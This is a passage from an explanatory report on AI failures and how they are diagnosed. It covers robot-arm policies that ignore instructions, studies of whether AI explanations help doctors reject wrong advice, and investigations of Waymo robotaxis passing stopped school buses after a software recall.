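$$L = L(s, \ell, a) + L(s', \ell, a')$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ and $s'$ are two scenes, $a$ and $a'$ are the correct movements, and each term is the ordinary training error. In simulation, success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. When the instruction asked for something new, success rose only from 21% to 28%. This smaller gain would be expected if the added data varied the positions more than the requests.

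The second scene must also look different to the policy. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer choose a movement from the instruction alone, and the original and mirrored images were too similar for it to tell which movement was correct.

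They repeated the experiment on a real UR5e arm with 400 demonstrations per policy. One policy got all 400 in a single layout, and the others got them spread over four. On object positions absent from every policy's training data, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the paired policy in 35 of 40. On the familiar layout, the single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the paired policy in 37. This is the best evidence here for a root cause, because changing the suspected condition while keeping the amount of data the same removed most of the failures.

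Huang, Shao and colleagues (*Breaking Lock-In*, 2026) blame a different part of training. They fine-tuned π0.5 on small sets of demonstrations with a single instruction, such as moving the right-hand cup to a box, and found that it still went to the right when told to take the left-hand cup. They think fine-tuning damages the visual encoder, so they penalise changes to its weights. When the robot runs, they compute its next correction under both the new instruction and the trained one, then amplify the difference, much as in the method for steering Alpamayo.

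A real arm moved the left-hand cup in 14 of 20 trials with the combination, and in 0 of 20 when either part was left out. Freezing the visual encoder completely gave 8 of 20, so some change to the encoder seems useful, and drift can't be the whole cause.

Grant and colleagues dispute the diagnosis and place the fault in the action part of the network, because a probe on the late layers of their models could still identify the type of instruction more than 99% of the time. The probe shows that information about the words is present, but it does not show that the visual encoder can still locate the left-hand cup, so it does not refute Huang and colleagues. *APT* (2026) argues instead that the action expert starts from random weights and distorts the vision-language model's grasp of language when the two train together. It proposes training the expert on images and movements before adding instructions.

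| Finding | Fix it suggests | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction selects a familiar movement | The same instruction in layouts that need different movements | Chen and colleagues, in simulation and on a real arm |
| Fine-tuning changes the visual encoder too much | Limit the change and contrast the two instructions | Huang and colleagues, in simulation and on real arms |
| The vision-language model carries the goal | Edit its activations to set the goal | Grant and colleagues, in simulation and only with the instruction removed |
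| Groups of neurons affect speed and height | Hold them at fixed values | Häon and colleagues, partly on a real arm |
| Some features rise before a failure | Stop the arm or ask for help | Rogers and colleagues measured the alarm but did not act on it |

When its instruction was replaced with meaningless filler, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 simulated episodes. Adding a single direction to one early layer of its vision-language model raised that to 113, while adding a random direction gave 6. The direction came from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so it restored a goal the policy could already carry out. The method therefore has no obvious use when the basket has been moved.

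Grant and colleagues also propose rules for diagnosing a failure from the arm's movement. An arm that moves confidently to the wrong place suggests a fault in the action expert, and one that never commits to a movement suggests a fault in the vision-language model. They derived these rules by disturbing each network and watching the arm. Inferring the faulty network from the movement is less reliable, because in Chen and colleagues' runs the arm also went confidently to the wrong place when a working action expert received the wrong goal.

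The simulation results carry over only partly to the physical arm. Grant and colleagues compared five VLAs in simulation but tested one model on one pair of tasks on the UR10e. The simulated runs also used fresh random numbers where the physical arm needed the recorded ones, so the two experiments differed slightly. In the displaced-object trials, a shift of about a centimetre was enough to make a replayed grasp fail, but the same grasp could succeed in a simulator that models contact too leniently.

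The real-arm studies used laboratory tables, a few objects, and policies fine-tuned on at most a few hundred demonstrations. A company that trains on many kitchens or warehouses may already have the variety that Chen and colleagues had to add, and its robots may fail for other reasons. Grant and colleagues advise testing any such policy on changed layouts before deployment. For the soup, a tester could move the basket one centimetre at a time and record where the arm lets go. If the release point follows the basket for the first few centimetres and then stops, the policy uses the picture, but only within the range of its demonstrations.

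## What explanations do to doctors' decisions

A tester can investigate why a robot drops the soup by moving the basket and running the trial again. A doctor who sees "pleural effusion" suggested beside a patient's X-ray has one film and one suggestion to accept or reject. Developers often add a heatmap or a written reason to help the doctor decide. Even if that explanation reflects what the model did, it may not be useful to the doctor if it doesn't make wrong advice easier to recognise.

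Doctors often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

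### One model presented as four

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations on chest X-rays. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each shown with a short patient history and one suggested finding, such as "Pneumonia". Participants marked the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

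The suggestion came alone for 20 films, with a heatmap for 20, with a written reason for 20 and with both for the rest. A single model made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each format came from a different AI system so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next.

It was a VLM, though a much simpler one than MedGemma. A convolutional network chose the finding, and a text generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote a reason for it. The generator had learned to produce evidence for whatever finding it received. The heatmap was a Grad-CAM map of the convolutional network.

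The wrong suggestions were the model's own mistakes. Three radiologists judged 160 suggestions, and the researchers picked 80 of them so that 70% were right, leaving out films on which the radiologists directly contradicted one another. The radiologists also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for factual correctness, which is different from faithfulness. Even if the model mistakes a collapsed lower lobe for pneumonia, its explanation can get a high rating for accurately describing the white area at the lung base.

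### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

Across all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both explanations, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. They also agreed with the model more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

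The overall result doesn't show this because agreeing with the model more often helps whenever the model is right. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30% of films with wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and a gain of 3.1 points on the other 70% cancels it. If the model were right 90% of the time, a gain of 0.8 points on those films would offset the same 7.3-point loss on the rest. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could conclude that written reasons were harmless, or even useful, while they made the model's errors harder to catch.

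Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, which gives four combinations.

| Advice | Explanation | Example from the study | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less accurate | Collapsed lung tissue suggested | The flaws help the reader reject the advice |
| Wrong | More accurate | Bleeding into the air sacs suggested | The reader accepts the error |
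| Right | Less accurate | Inhaled material in the lungs suggested | The reader doubts good advice |
| Right | More accurate | Pneumonia suggested | The reader accepts good advice |

When the advice was wrong and the written reason was in the more accurate half, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. When the advice was right and the explanation was in the less accurate half, participants given a written reason did 6.6 points better than those given a heatmap. In both cases, participants seem to have accepted the text with little regard for its quality.

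Participants reacted more to the quality of the heatmaps. In the second and third rows of the table, a heatmap lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In the first and last rows, accuracy with both a heatmap and a written reason was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with the written reason alone and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. Participants who correctly rejected a suggestion rated the heatmap as more useful when it was less accurate.

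A heatmap can therefore warn doctors if it tends to look wrong when the model is wrong. In a clinic, though, doctors see all four combinations without knowing which one they are looking at, and across all four together the explanations made no significant difference.

The benefit of combining the two explanations is better supported than the findings about text. It remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, while some of the other effects did not.

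Participants' preferences were a poor guide to how the explanations affected their decisions. They ranked written reasons first and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They guessed that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that let its doctors choose would probably end up with written reasons alone, the version with which participants did worst when the system's advice was wrong.

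### Step-by-step reasons from GPT-4

A study with a more capable VLM and more experienced readers had a more favourable result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed free-text diagnoses for 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, which had seen the images, in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in, so the wrong advice again came from real model mistakes.

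| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis right (of 20 cases) | Right diagnoses followed (%) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) | Accuracy compared with no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 | 81–90 | 25–31 | +5.0 |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 | 75–88 | 63–80 | +2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis | 16 | 91–94 | 30 | +12.2 |

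The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. "Followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, even if they would have reached it anyway.

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was clearly above zero (uncertainty range 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their results only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasons repeated its diagnosis in 30% of cases. They did so less often than radiologists who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Their advantage over the latter group came mainly from following correct advice more often. They also received slightly more correct advice, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step.

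The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference.

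Spitzer et al. and Kayser et al. draw nearly opposite conclusions from fairly consistent data. In both experiments, readers given written reasons readily accepted right advice, but written reasons alone did not make wrong advice easier to reject than no explanation did. The radiologists' experience and the longer reasons, which averaged nearly 190 words, may each have kept the harm smaller in the GPT-4 study. That study had only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

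The ranked list seems to have been worse than no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other options because a list of five looks complete.

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists used a VLM's output either as a list of findings alone or with its full reasoning. The full reasoning saved them substantial time, whereas with the list alone they still had to locate and describe each finding themselves. The study asked them in a questionnaire whether the AI had biased them, but radiologists misled by fluent text may not realize it.

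### High ratings and small gains in 51 studies

Most of the older evidence is about heatmaps rather than text. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging models. In 37 of them, the explanation scored parts of the input, most often with Grad-CAM. None of the 33 methods reviewed is a free-text reason from a generative model, so the review's conclusions apply mainly to image classifiers.

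Explanations improved clinicians' understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it and their trust in 24 of 33. Decisions improved in 23 of 34, but some of those studies compared AI with explanations to no AI. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, although 5.2 of the 6.0 points of improvement came from the prediction. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

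Two other studies that the reviewers considered sound were more discouraging. In one, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy among 28 clinicians looking for breast cancer. In the other, 45 physicians in an emergency department received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. The 51 studies had a median of ten clinicians each, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

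*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* shows the same pattern in mammography. Radiologists had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis after a correct suggestion and a 72% chance of an incorrect one after an incorrect suggestion. Heatmaps and numerical explanations made no significant difference, even though they consulted the heatmaps often. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about visual, written and combined explanations. The physicians preferred a box on the image with a written report, and 88% thought it important that AI explain its diagnosis. Across all the methods, half of them trusted false diagnoses.

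Explanations have also improved doctors' decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% when the AI explained its output and 79.1% when it did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 23% with explanations and 32% without. An explanation may help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm by showing that the AI flagged something harmless.

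The benefit may also depend on which doctors are reading the X-ray. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which marks on the X-ray improved the accuracy of 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors but not that of 106 radiologists.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their model, which was not a VLM, compares parts of the image with parts of its training images and estimates the age from the resemblance, so its explanation consists of similar images with heatmaps.

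Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was small enough to be chance, and practice may have contributed to it, since the explanation always came last.

Some participants did worse with explanations than without them. One participant's agreement with the model fell from 97% of images to 69%, while another's rose from 49% to 98%. Two agreed with the model on every image in both stages. Age, clinical experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, but a hospital would learn which staff found them helpful only after they had used the system.

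The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days, so relying on it was usually right. Nicolson and colleagues counted a decision as appropriate if the participant relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or ignored it when it was not. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference. Participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations.

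### Where intensive-care doctors look

One reason explanations don't expose bad advice may be that doctors don't turn to them when they suspect the advice is wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient, a nurse and a screen showing AI advice. The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change their doses.

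The researchers wrote both the safe and the unsafe recommendations themselves instead of using a model, and based the explanations on types used for dosing systems.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, fixing their eyes on it 962 times on average, compared with 704 times when the advice was safe. Most of the extra looking went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

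For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses were close to the safe recommendations and far from the unsafe ones, so they appear to have recognised the danger largely from the recommended dose itself. A VLM's false finding may be harder to catch, because a mistaken report of "pleural effusion" usually isn't as obviously wrong as an excessive dose can be.

### Validation, debugging and better explanations

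Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that thorough testing, both on the developer's data and at other hospitals, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite this view as a challenge to the case for explainable AI in healthcare. By this argument, knowing how often a model's positive calls are wrong at their own hospital helps doctors more than a heatmap that looks equally convincing on right and wrong calls.

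Experiments give little sign that explanations reliably separate right advice from wrong for individual patients. This weakens the objection that an error rate describes a group of patients, while the doctor has to decide about one. Validation would have to include tests that swap the images, to catch models that score well without using the film. Validation also doesn't show why a model fails, which the people who repair it need to know.

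Developers and auditors are in a better position to use explanations. If they suspect that a model relies on chest drains, they can look at hundreds of heatmaps, paint out the drains and run the model again on the edited films. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent about 40 seconds on each film and could do none of this, so their results don't count against explanations as a debugging tool. But that use needs its own evidence. Nicolson and colleagues mention debugging as a separate purpose, and also cite work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model had learned a misleading shortcut. In an audit, a heatmap is useful mainly for suggesting which edit to try.

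Ud Din and colleagues take a third view, that the type of explanation matters more than whether there is one. They see more promise in examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, because these make the reader compare instead of just looking at the coloured areas of a heatmap. In the largest study of explanation by example, counterfactual images beat two heatmap methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, its 118 participants were not medical experts, and the written reasons in Kayser and colleagues' study also earned high ratings. The studies that measured decisions were small. Showing similar cases to 16 clinicians raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and Nicolson and colleagues' model, which also explains by example, produced no significant gain.

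A simpler addition is the model's certainty. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' reading of suspicious breast lesions, but a heatmap with a certainty score raised their accuracy by 2.8%. A VLM's certainty score would help only if high certainty went with right answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B confidently gave the wrong answer for every collapsed lung.

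Presenting the evidence for and against a diagnosis would suit a VLM best. Ten clinicians who received such contrasting explanations made more accurate diagnoses, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. A VLM can easily write both sides, but GPT-4's ranked lists of possible diagnoses led radiologists to repeat its wrong diagnoses most often. Those lists gave reasons for each option but none against. A direct test would show a VLM's real mistakes on chest films to three groups of doctors, one with only the answer, one with the model's reason and one with the strongest case on each side, and count how many mistakes each group caught.

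## Robotaxis that kept passing school buses after a recall

The doctors in those experiments judged errors that researchers had chosen in advance, but an investigator of an error on a public road learns of it afterwards and must rely on what the car recorded. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faced this problem when its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Its engineers found a cause and updated the software, but cars kept passing stopped buses.

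### The first reports and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no human operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of the incident from a media report and described it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

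Atlanta's school district had already reported six violations by Waymo cars since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, the car drove on while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when buses run.

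According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, engineers investigated in October why its cars were passing school buses more often and identified a fault. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA's director of defects investigation, Topka (2025), asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had paused operations during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It did not pause operations, and the district told CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), that the company had refused to.

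### The cause that Waymo gave

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus could detect that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The correction made cars keep waiting for the bus even when they were in the way.

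On this account, the error occurred only when the old rule was combined with the new predictions, since Waymo reports that it appeared only with the August release. Changing either one should have stopped it. Waymo changed the rule and did not report changing the predictions.

Waymo's explanation is specific and plausible, but it may not cover every incident, even those before the fix. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames, so any incident before that release must have had another cause. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district told CBS News that its count alone had reached 20 by 1 December. The two may have counted differently, or Waymo may have attributed some incidents to something else.

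### Incidents after the fix

Five of the first 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence against the fix, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November and those cars may not have had it yet.

Later violations are harder to explain away. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that an incident on 19 December brought the district's count to at least 22. The count reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

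There were five more violations in the eight weeks after the letter, or about 0.6 a week, which is less than half the earlier rate. But holidays took up perhaps three of those weeks. At the old rate, we would expect seven or eight violations in the other five weeks, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. We therefore can't tell from the count whether the software improved. A better measure would be violations per stopped bus the cars met, and NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of those encounters for every vehicle.

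One incident has a much more detailed public account, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Early on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

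The board's account is preliminary, and it is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin. It later began looking into another incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether their recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

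Most of the violations came after the fix, so the update left at least one cause in place. The violations didn't necessarily become more frequent, because nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, compared with about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the fix.

### Whether a vision-language model was involved

Waymo's system includes a vision-language model (VLM). *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model with two main parts. One combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions. The other, the "Driving VLM", uses camera images to interpret rare and complicated scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. Waymo (2026) explained that VLMs provide high-level "hints" but are too slow for real-time control and have too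 little spatial awareness to work alone.

The hints can still influence the driving. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both parts feeding a third network, whose outputs include driving actions and predictions about other road users.

The public documents don't show that the VLM was at fault. Waymo published these descriptions after the recalled software had gone out, and they don't establish that the August 2025 release worked this way. In the recall report, Waymo attributes the problem to a new way of predicting other road users and doesn't mention a VLM. It does write that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", but this describes a software decision, and nothing suggests that a model wrote out its reasons as the Alpamayo driving models do.

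In the 12 January incident, a remote agent's wrong answer was probably one of the causes. The car had stopped and asked, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", and it would probably have stayed there if the agent had answered "Yes" instead of "No". In a filing with California's utilities regulator about failed traffic lights, Waymo describes its cars as waiting until remote staff respond. The board has not explained why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. It also hasn't identified the software that produced the question or explained why that software could not answer it from the images. A VLM can answer this sort of question, but no public document shows that Waymo used one to try to answer it here.

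Most of the later incidents have no public explanation. The recalled fault may have persisted in some situations, the software may have had a second fault, or remote staff may have made more mistakes. The cause may also differ between incidents.

### What investigators can see

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, gives a good idea of what an outside investigator works with. For each incident without a crash, the agency asked for the car's video from 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for the exact software version and a rendering, synchronized with the video, of the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. Waymo had to explain each decision briefly and provide its tests, simulations and own assessment of the causes. Failure to comply can cost up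 to $27,874 per violation per day.

Such records could be used to test Waymo's explanation. If the recalled fault caused an incident, the rendering should show the software predicting that the driver of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, intended to move while the stop arm was still out. If the software predicted that all of these vehicles would stay put, the car must have driven on for another reason.

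The letter doesn't request the networks' weights or activations, or a working copy of the software. Liu and colleagues could scale down a suspect component and ask the model the same questions again, and Manalu and colleagues could rewrite a driving model's sentence and have it plan from the same images. Without similar access, NHTSA's staff can't remove the August change from the software and check whether the car would then have waited. Waymo can, so the agency depends on the company to choose the right experiments and report them fully.

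Laboratory access alone would not have been enough, though. A VLM's weights would not show what the agent in Michigan saw, but the remote-assistance video might.

The public sees much less than NHTSA does. Companies may claim confidentiality for business information and supply a second, redacted version for publication. Presumably for that reason, Waymo's published reply in another case, about a child struck by one of its cars in Santa Monica in January 2026, contains NHTSA's questions but not Waymo's answers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing in the recall query, reports that NHTSA treats the number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore know that most incidents followed the fix, but not how many there were.

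### Duties to log, report and explain

In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica collision within five days (NHTSA, 2026). Driving past a bus without hitting anything is not a crash, which helps explain why the agency first heard of the Atlanta incident from the media. Companies must also report safety defects, and NHTSA can demand records and explanations, as it did here. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, once they establish a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. The original text applies the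 high-risk rules from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that apply depend on whether that change has become law. The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

### How to tell whether a fix worked

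Waymo told Reuters that its cars have received no citations since March 2026, its latest evidence that they have improved (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and acts on it. According to Waymo's chronology, the first known event caused by the recalled fault led to no citation, and the company's staff found it through their own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

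Even if the violations had stopped in November 2025, it would have been unclear which change stopped them, because the update also contained other improvements to behaviour around stopped buses. To separate the effects, Waymo could replay recorded encounters in simulation with only the priority rule changed, then with only the prediction method changed back. In its recall report, Waymo states that validation was successful but doesn't describe the tests.

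Replays can test only situations the cars have already encountered. Staged stops with real buses could test others without putting children at risk, and Waymo has worked with the Austin district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights. A pause during school hours would have protected students while the company ran such tests. The pause itself would not have shown whether the fix worked, because the cars would not have encountered school buses.

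Waymo's experience with freeways shows this limit. In 2026, after trouble around construction zones, the company restricted freeway driving until it had identified and dealt with the root causes, and it began resuming freeway trips on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo recalled its software over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The two faults may have different causes, but Waymo had resumed freeway trips believing it had dealt with the first.

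Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a fix based on the company's explanation, just as the satellite wheels kept failing after a fix for the design flaw that investigators first blamed. The conflict between the priority rule and the new predictions may well have caused most of the incidents that autumn, while something else caused the later ones. But the recall report isn't enough to explain why Waymo's cars pass school buses. For that, the company or NHTSA would have to explain the later incidents too, correct whatever caused them, and then see the cars encounter stopped buses for a full school year without passing any.
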